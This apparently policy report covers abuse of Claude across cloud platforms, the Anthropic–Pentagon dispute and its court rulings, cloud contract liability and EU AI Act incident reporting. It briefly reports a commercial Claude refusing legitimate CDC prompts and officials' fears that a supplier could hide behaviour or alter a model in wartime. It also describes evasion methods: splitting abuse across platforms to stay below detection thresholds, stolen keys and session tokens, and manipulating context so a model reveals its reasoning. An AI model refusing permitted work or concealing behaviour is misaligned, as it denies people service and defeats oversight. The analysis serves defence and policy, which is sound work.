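A thief with keys to several platforms is harder to catch than one with a key to only one. Suppose each platform selling Claude investigates an actor after 50 suspicious requests in a week. The thief sends 120 that week, split evenly over Anthropic's direct API, Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud. Each platform counts 30 and does nothing, although the total is more than twice the threshold.

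All four platforms could lower the threshold to 30 suspicious requests a week. That would catch this attacker, but it would also flag every honest customer who makes between 30 and 49, such as a firm that writes fake phishing emails for staff training. If each platform had 200 customers like that, reviewers would get 800 extra cases a week. The attacker could then send only 29 requests a week to each platform.

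Pooling the counts would reveal the attacker without lowering the threshold. Any two platforms would be enough, because their combined count would be 60. Anthropic operates Claude on both its own API and Foundry, so it might be able to find the attacker alone. Amazon and Google would have to share their counts with each other or with Anthropic.

The companies would first have to realise that the accounts belonged to the same attacker. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which listed information the companies could exchange. The list includes account details, the networks that requests come from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

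Each of these identifiers has weaknesses. The account details would have nothing in common if the attacker had stolen the four keys from four different companies. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. An ordinary hash changes when someone alters a single word, and Anthropic describes distillers sending tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. Hashes can also link the wrong people, since two insurers that bought the same claims software might send identical instructions to Claude every day.

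Behaviour is probably the best clue, but also the most sensitive to share. The companies might only need to share suspicion scores and coded identifiers, not prompts. Even those can count as personal data in Europe, so the companies would need rules on what to share, how long to keep it and who can see it. A bank that keeps its own records under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would reasonably want to know whether its alerts were going into a shared database.

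Someone would also have to hold the data. If Anthropic did, it would learn about customers who had chosen Bedrock partly to keep their data from Anthropic. Amazon and Google would be giving each other information about customers they compete for. A separate body with no models to sell would be easier to trust, but the companies would have to agree on one and pay for it.

### What the companies share now

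The closest thing to such a body is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the three large cloud providers already belong to the same organisation as the developers whose models they sell. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the members' agreement to share information to March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI, including jailbreaks.

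Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation. Their cooperation seems to have been fairly limited. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that fear of antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

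Under antitrust law, competitors who jointly decide whom to refuse, or when to release a product, can look like a cartel. In-house lawyers may therefore advise engineers not to call their counterparts at another company, even about a plain case of fraud. According to Just Security, some sharing is probably legal already, but uncertainty discourages it. Congress addressed a similar problem in 2015 with a law protecting companies that exchange information about cyber threats. That law might cover information about a stolen AWS key, but probably not about a distillation campaign.

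Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill in July 2026 to close the gap. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) would give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims if they worked together in good faith and only to address certain security risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and help with biological or cyber weapons. Joint action against a group like Storm-2139, which resold access to people making sexual images, wouldn't clearly qualify. The Just Security article makes a good case for the bill, but its authors also advised the sponsors on it.

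Competition may explain some of the caution that the law doesn't, since each member of the forum might prefer not to tell its rivals how much abuse it missed. The forum also leaves out start-ups and SpaceXAI, so a distiller that lost access to Claude could move to a company that doesn't get the warnings.

Companies exchange some information outside the forum. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't say which cloud providers, or whether they shared anything in return. In September, the three US agencies urged companies to compare activity across model providers, clouds and the services that connect customers to many models, which suggests that companies weren't already doing this well. ProMarket mentions plans for a centre where companies could exchange information on AI security, modelled on the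 centres other industries use for cyber threats.

### Remedies and their cost to honest customers

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, and even a modest check could wipe out the profit of a seller who makes $15 from each one. They are less effective against a large buyer. The grey market already includes brokers who create false credentials and people whose biometric data lets somebody else pass a check. Identity checks do nothing about stolen accounts, because the victim has already passed the check. Honest customers would have to give their identity documents to an outside firm, and some would lose access by mistake. A large company can have one administrator submit documents, but a student or freelance developer has to submit their own.

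Limits on new accounts reduce the number of exchanges each one can make. At Alibaba's peak, nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. If new accounts could make only 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 of them, at least until the accounts were old enough to be exempt. Fraudsters let accounts age for this reason. The limits would mainly hurt start-ups, since a company that launched a popular product could reach the limit on its first morning.

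A narrower limit would do less damage. Distillers change the material that comes before Claude's reasoning in a conversation to make the model reveal that reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this, a restriction most customers would never notice. Amazon and Google could hold back free credits until a new customer had paid a first bill. This would hurt students and small firms that need the credits most, but they could still use the models.

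Protecting credentials is the main defence against theft. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. The insurer's programmers would have to build and maintain the system that renews them, and if it failed overnight, the claims software would stop working. But the change would also protect the insurer from a bill of tens of thousands of dollars a day. Spending alerts and prompt logs would help it notice a theft sooner.

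Okta also wants AI companies to require passkeys, which tie a login to a device, when customers sign up. It says it hasn't seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells this technology, and criminals have had little reason to get around passkeys while so many services don't require them. Passkeys also don't protect a login session once a thief has copied its token, the digital pass that keeps a user logged in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen session tokens.

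Of these remedies, only sharing intelligence could reveal the attacker who splits 120 requests over four platforms. But it could also make mistakes much more harmful. If Amazon wrongly flagged the insurer and the other companies acted on its warning, the insurer could lose access to every version of Claude in a day, and perhaps to other models. A company that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to check its own records, and the customer should be able to find out where the warning came from and challenge it.

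The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This seems harder to justify, because an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. For an insurer deciding claims or a hospital summarising records, that could be more dangerous than losing access, which they would at least notice.

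None of this would stop a company that buys conversations instead of access. According to Anthropic, data vendors sold SenseTime conversations that people had with Claude through other companies' apps and routing services, and SenseTime trained models partly on them. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route harder to close than direct attacks. The original user may be an honest customer with a verified identity, a well-protected key and an ordinary question, and the cloud company would see nothing wrong with the request. The sale happens afterwards, on a server that neither the cloud company nor Anthropic controls.

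## Claude in Pentagon networks, supplied through other companies

Anthropic knew that the US military was using Claude, whereas proxy resellers hide their customers from the company. But Anthropic couldn't see the military's work, because it supplied the model through other companies and the prompts stayed on government networks. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain.

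### Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud

Claude reached many defence and intelligence users through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software mostly to governments and armed forces. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to offer Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024).

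Claude ran in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described the environment as one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems. Amazon provided the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its service for running AI models. TechPowerUp noted that few companies had the accreditation, so the partnership let Anthropic reach users on classified networks without building its own accredited cloud.

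Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described later arrangements in her August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

| Start | What the government got | Who dealt with the government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude inside contractors' products, such as Palantir's | The contractor, which got Claude from Anthropic |
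| March 2025 | Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users | Anthropic's partner platforms |
| July 2025 | Help with using AI across the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | Claude Gov for all three branches of government | Anthropic, through the General Services Administration |

Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon by mid-2025. But when officials later complained about Anthropic's conduct during a military operation, they cited the terms of its contract with a prime contractor, the company that deals with the government and brings in other suppliers.

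Anthropic's role on military systems ended when it handed over the model. It couldn't see prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the scoring couldn't block anything. These details come from Anthropic's head of public sector, and Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence against them.

The military also had a looser usage policy than commercial customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks people without a human decision. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon agreed to this policy, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

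### The operation of January 2026

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much less is publicly known about what Claude did in any particular operation.

The best-known case is the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while speaking to a software supplier. Judge Lin did not name the executive, the supplier or the operation in summarising his statement. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the supplier as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture, according to Bot Mutiny's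 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The link to Venezuela therefore rests on press reports, and neither court's account explains what Claude did, such as whether it summarised documents or helped plan the raid.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic learned of the operation from the contractor, officials, the press or someone else, though it couldn't have found out from the prompts. The executive might have been asking whether Claude could do the job reliably, or whether the job was legal or moral.

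Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured officials that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation. Michael still concluded that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic had put its question to a contractor, and officials who couldn't be sure what it meant treated it as a warning. Talking to the Pentagon directly might have settled the matter sooner.

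### The argument over lawful use

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform that gives its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

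The government's main objection was to letting a supplier overrule elected officials. Congress and the courts already set limits on surveillance and the use of force, and the president commands the military. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who uses AI badly. Hegseth argued that if Anthropic could forbid something the law allowed, it would hold a veto over military operations.

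Officials also worried about delay and confusion in combat. Suppose dozens of armed drones approach a base, too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The commander would need to know in advance whether the software will work and whether the contract permits its use. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. There would be no time for that in such an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but an offer to grant exceptions by phone would still have worried a commander.

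Another objection was technical. Nobody can inspect a large AI model and list everything it will do, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Michael warned that the model could have hidden biases and that its supplier might change its behaviour during a war. Contractors had also built Claude into their own products, so the Pentagon might depend on Anthropic's decisions even in systems it bought from other companies.

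Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude, which it had trained and tested, was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about Americans, far more than its staff could ever read. Claude could combine them into a profile of each person without breaking laws written when that was impractical. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

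Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons, because the company knows a good deal about how its model fails. The Pentagon can also run its own tests, however. On surveillance, Anthropic identified a gap in the law, but a private contract is a poor substitute for legislation. It binds only one supplier's customers, and the supplier can change it without asking the people under surveillance. Until Congress acts, such a contract may be one of the few limits available.

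Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. He was treating Claude as both dangerous to national security and essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

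### Two designations and two courts

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

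Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Cases under the newer law must be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
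| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them publicly, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own model. The government's explanation had also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

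The judge also pointed to the government's interest in Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. Amodei talked with White House officials about working together on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use it. The government seems unlikely to want a powerful hacking model from a company it seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In the court's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover such restrictions, whatever the company's motives. They also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, rather than for its views on AI.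 They saw no conflict with Judge Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded it means deliberate deception, not restrictions that a supplier openly insists on. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. The dissent is more convincing. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover almost any company that might replace Anthropic. An official could then apply the label to whichever supplier refused his terms.

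*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the request still appears to be pending, and the section 4713 designation remains in force. The government can also continue its appeal of Judge Lin's ruling.

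### Claude on the commercial clouds after the label

Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. He barred every company that does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell to the military, so the order, taken literally, would have required them to stop selling Claude to everyone, including the Dutch insurer.

The government later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order. But at a hearing in March its lawyer wouldn't agree to a ban on enforcing it, and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Even an unlawful order could frighten contractors, because the Pentagon could quietly stop giving them work. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions.

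All three cloud companies continued to work with Anthropic. They joined Project Glasswing in April and were selling Fable 5 in June. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. It is less clear when each cloud company withdrew Claude from its defence services, or what it told those customers.

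After Judge Lin's injunction in March, the administration cleared government staff and contractors to continue using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the second designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

That leaves contractors to separate their work, because a cloud platform can't reliably do it for them. Suppose a software firm uses Claude on Bedrock to write code for the Dutch insurer and for the US Army. A request for a function that sorts dates looks the same for either client. The firm could keep the Army project in its own AWS account and block Claude there with a service control policy. It would then have to keep anyone from copying code between the projects, and convince the Army that it had done so.

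Contractors may find it easier to drop Claude altogether. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so. Before Judge Lin's injunction, one of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic can therefore also lose civilian customers because of a label meant for military systems.

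### What contract terms can achieve

Suppose an intelligence analyst used Claude in Palantir's platform to build profiles of a million Americans and give each a risk score. Anthropic wouldn't see the prompts or the scores. If it heard about the project, it could complain to Palantir under their contract, and Palantir would have to confront its own customer about work that might be classified. Palantir would have little commercial reason to do so, and Anthropic would struggle to prove its complaint without the records.

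The terms could still influence people who want to follow them. An agency's lawyers might reject the project because the contract forbids it, or a manager might ask for an exception. The Pentagon's effort to remove the two bans suggests it expected them to matter. But such terms work much better against careless users than against an agency that has decided to ignore them and controls all the evidence.

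An inspector with a security clearance could make the terms easier to enforce by working inside the government, examining the risk scores and a sample of prompts, and telling Anthropic only whether users had followed the policy. This would protect military secrets and wouldn't give Anthropic any say during an operation. It would depend on the government being willing to let the inspector report a violation, and on both sides first agreeing what counts as mass surveillance. A score designed to detect requests for biological weapons, for example, might not flag a spreadsheet of Americans' addresses.

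### Training and refusals

Restrictions trained into Claude are part of the model, so they work on a classified network where Anthropic can see nothing. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic prevents Claude from helping with certain tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a constitution, a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy.

This works best when the request itself reveals the danger. A request for instructions to make nerve gas is fairly easy to recognise. But an analyst who asks Claude to match two lists of names might be looking for duplicate payroll entries or tracking protesters. A request to identify a vehicle in an image may not show whether the answer will go to a human officer or straight to a weapon. If Claude refused all such requests, it would be useless for much ordinary military work.

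Refusals also cause trouble for legitimate users. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The government later cited the incident in court, even though the agency had been using the wrong version for its work.

A customer can test for refusals before relying on a model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each new version of Claude before approving it. A deployed model doesn't change, so an officer would get the version that passed the tests. But testing can't cover every situation, and it might miss behaviour a supplier had deliberately hidden. The D.C. Circuit added that the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever, so it would eventually need new versions from Anthropic. These concerns are fair, but they apply equally to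 any other company's model.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. He was criticising a competitor, but OpenAI's safeguards would also face the problem of recognising a forbidden use from the prompt alone.

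### Withdrawing supply

On commercial platforms, Anthropic can have a model withdrawn within hours, as it did with Fable 5 in June. On the Pentagon's classified networks, it could only stop providing new versions and support, while the military continued to run the version it had.

Anthropic might not have been free to stop serving the Pentagon immediately. Hegseth announced that the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition, though Anthropic had offered to help. A supplier that wanted to cut off a government immediately because of serious abuse could face the same threats, as well as use of the Defense Production Act.

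A refusal to supply also works only while the customer has no good alternative. Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, including everything on Maven, Palantir's military data system. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he called the change "great", and that users preferred newer OpenAI models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had a strong incentive to present the move as a success, but even if the new models were somewhat worse, the Pentagon could do without Claude after about six months.

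Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers, which would protect it if one fell behind its competitors or went out of business. It could also much more quickly replace the next company to object to a military use.

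## Contracts and laws that assign responsibility for misuse through a cloud

The Pentagon could negotiate with Anthropic over the terms for Claude, but an ordinary Bedrock customer accepts standard terms by sending its first request, and its staff may never read them. Those terms make the customer responsible for nearly everything that happens in its account. Laws in Europe and California separately require the model's developer to report serious incidents, even when another company runs the model and holds the evidence.

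### The contracts behind one Bedrock account

When the Dutch insurer uses Claude on Bedrock, it has one contract with Amazon and another with Anthropic. The first consists of the AWS Customer Agreement and the AWS Service Terms, and the Service Terms take priority if the two conflict. The second is Anthropic's licence for Bedrock, which includes the Usage Policy.

AWS itself sells some models on Bedrock, such as Alibaba's Qwen, but Anthropic sells Claude. If the insurer has a dispute with Anthropic over Claude, Amazon's Marketplace rules require the insurer to settle it directly with Anthropic, even though the invoice comes from Amazon.

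The contract between Amazon and Anthropic isn't public. It may include a human review requirement, since AWS says on its data retention page that some model providers require Amazon to carry out human review as a condition of access to their models. The insurer can't check what the two companies have agreed about its account.

The insurer's main duty is to control its own users. The Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) makes a customer responsible for all activity in its account, authorised or not, unless Amazon caused the problem by breaking the agreement. This includes anything done by a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key. If the insurer runs a chatbot for policyholders and learns that one of them is breaking the rules, it must end that person's access immediately. Anthropic's licence also requires the insurer to warn users that Claude's factual statements may be false.

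A use that Amazon permits can still break Anthropic's policy. AWS advises public-sector customers to check the model provider's policy before building, because some restrictions are absolute and others can be lifted only with the provider's approval. An Amazon account manager therefore can't give the insurer permission for something Anthropic forbids.

Amazon, like Anthropic, can request information to verify that a customer is following its terms. AWS also requires everything a customer submits through its website to be accurate and complete. A customer who stated a false purpose on the use-case form for Claude would break that rule even if they never misused the model.

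Amazon can suspend the insurer as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the insurer's use threatens anyone's security, could be fraudulent or could expose Amazon to liability. If the insurer can't fix the problem, or hasn't fixed it after 30 days of suspension, Amazon can end the contract. Anthropic can also suspend access to Claude, and accepts no liability for the insurer's resulting losses.

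| | Amazon | Anthropic | The insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Asks the insurer; can review stored text from Claude Fable | Asks the insurer | Searches its own logs and questions its users |
| Suspend | One model, Bedrock or other AWS services | Access to Claude, presumably with Amazon's help | Its employees and policyholders |
| Recover money | Costs of outsiders' claims about the insurer's use | Costs of outsiders' claims about the insurer's inputs or violations | Costs of intellectual property claims, from Anthropic; capped damages for most other losses |

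### Who pays when an outsider is harmed

Suppose an employee of the insurer uses Claude to write phishing emails, and a furniture maker loses €3 million to them. The furniture maker sues the insurer, Amazon and Anthropic.

The insurer has agreed to indemnify Amazon and Anthropic, which means it must cover their losses from certain claims. It must defend Amazon and Amazon's licensors against claims about the insurer's use of AWS, and pay for the time Amazon's staff spend answering related subpoenas. It must also defend Anthropic, because phishing violates the Usage Policy. The indemnity to Anthropic doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of contract. According to ConductAtlas, the August version of Amazon's agreement still included the indemnity to Amazon.

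Anthropic's indemnity to the insurer covers only intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's claim that Claude reproduced a book. Amazon offers similar protection for its own Nova models and some AWS services, but its list of covered services didn't include Claude in May.

For most other losses, the insurer can recover from Anthropic no more than it paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. If it spent $40,000 on Claude in that period and faulty summaries led it to overpay claims by $2 million, it could recover at most $40,000. Amazon's cap is similar. The indemnities have no cap, so the phishing case could cost the insurer far more than it paid for the model. To pursue Anthropic, the insurer would first have to spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally, then go to a single arbitrator in Dublin.

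The furniture maker never accepted any of these terms, so the caps and the arbitration clause don't bind it. It could sue Amazon or Anthropic under ordinary national law, but would probably have to prove that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. If the employee used Claude Opus 4.8 and the insurer kept no logs, nobody would have the prompts.

A customer can reasonably bear most of the cost of its own employees' misconduct, because it hires them and decides what they can use. The case for charging it for thefts is weaker, because a ten-person firm that loses a key may have no security staff, while Amazon can watch for sudden changes in traffic across millions of requests. In Permiso's 2024 experiment with an exposed key, Amazon took 42 days after the first malicious use to block the activity on Bedrock. Under the standard terms, a customer would have been responsible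 for the activity throughout that period.

### The 2026 changes to the clause on Anthropic

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Amazon wrote its data-sharing rule into the Service Terms. Under the clause ConductAtlas recorded, customers who consented were instructing Amazon to send their text to Anthropic for processing under Anthropic's data protection terms.

Amazon deleted that clause on 1 September. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Amazon kept the right to review text when it detects a potential violation. Amazon also added that users of Kiro, its coding tool, may have their text stored and reviewed if they select certain models. AWS's revisions dated 11 September and 13 October concerned other services.

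Amazon promises in the Customer Agreement not to disclose customers' content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. The June clause, now deleted, created an exception for Anthropic. Without it, a customer's earlier consent no longer counts under the Service Terms as an instruction to send text to Anthropic. Amazon could restore the clause by posting a new version of its terms.

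The same promise limits what Amazon can voluntarily share after an attack. The clause on usage information that ConductAtlas recorded would probably let Amazon tell Anthropic about a suspension, but Amazon would need a legal reason to forward the prompts. The terms explicitly let Amazon report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but the clauses on Bedrock contain no equivalent permission for cyberattacks.

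### Who has which role under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does with AI. A general-purpose model, such as Claude, is one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is the company that develops it and places it on the European market under its own name.

Selling a model through a cloud doesn't transfer the provider's duties to the cloud company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats first offering a model through a cloud service as placing it on the market, just like first offering it through an API or a download. If another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the developer will probably still be the model's provider unless it clearly excluded use in the EU, according to the law firm BCLP in *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*. Anthropic doesn't exclude the EU, since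 it sells Claude to European customers through its Irish company.

| Role | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Develops the model and places it on the EU market | Anthropic for Claude; Amazon for Nova |
| Downstream provider | Builds a model into an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service | The insurer with its own chatbot; Amazon with Kiro |
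| Distributor | Makes an AI system available without being its provider or importer | A shop selling another company's finished chatbot |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its work | The insurer, when its staff summarise claims files |

Amazon's role as the host of Claude doesn't fit this scheme well. The Act defines a distributor as a company that supplies an AI system, and Bedrock supplies a model that customers build into their own systems. Regulators might still decide that Bedrock's version of Claude counts as a system. But the Act's duties for distributors mainly concern high-risk systems, so Amazon would take on few new duties for ordinary uses. Amazon runs the model, holds any stored prompts and controls the accounts, yet the Act doesn't clearly require it to report an incident involving Claude.

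Customers don't usually take over Anthropic's duties either. A business that integrates a model without modifying it only has to follow the rules for AI systems, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

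The Commission judges this mainly by computing power. The modification would normally have to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. The insurer doesn't know how much went into Claude. If it can't estimate the amount, it can use a substitute threshold, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for the most capable models. Training Claude further on a few thousand claims files would use a tiny fraction of that.

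The insurer could take on heavier duties depending on how it uses the model. The Act lists pricing life insurance for individuals as a high-risk use, but summarising claims files probably isn't one. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this as an early warning system. If the insurer built the pricing tool itself, it would be the provider and would have to report these incidents. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

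### Incident reports in Europe

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. The code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon's signature covers its duties as the provider of its own models and doesn't make it the provider of Claude.

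| Consequence | First report due after the provider learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a provider must report infrastructure cases on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the five-day limit. After the first report, the provider must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

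The deadline depends on when the provider learns of an incident, which is the main difficulty for models sold through clouds. Anthropic might find the relevant prompts soon after an attack that used its own API, but if the attack used Bedrock, it might hear about them weeks later or never. A provider could even benefit from not asking, since it has no deadline to meet for an incident it doesn't know about.

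To prevent this, the Code requires providers to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report problems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Amazon could use that channel to alert Anthropic, but the Code doesn't oblige it to do so for a model it only hosts. Media reports won't help much either, because a news story about a power cut is unlikely to name the model the attacker used.

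According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission is concerned that relevant information may be scattered or overwritten before a provider learns of an incident. It therefore wants providers to set up ways of tracking this information in advance. Anthropic would struggle to do this alone on Bedrock because it doesn't receive the text it would need to store. The Commission also makes clear that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce companies' fear of reporting too early.

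It is also unclear what providers have to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria open. The furniture maker's €3 million loss might count as serious harm to property, but a provider might treat it as ordinary fraud. If Anthropic reported every phishing case, the AI Office could miss the important ones, but a provider that sets its own threshold has an incentive to set it high.

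The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines GPAI providers*. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Fable came out in June 2026, so it gets no such grace period.

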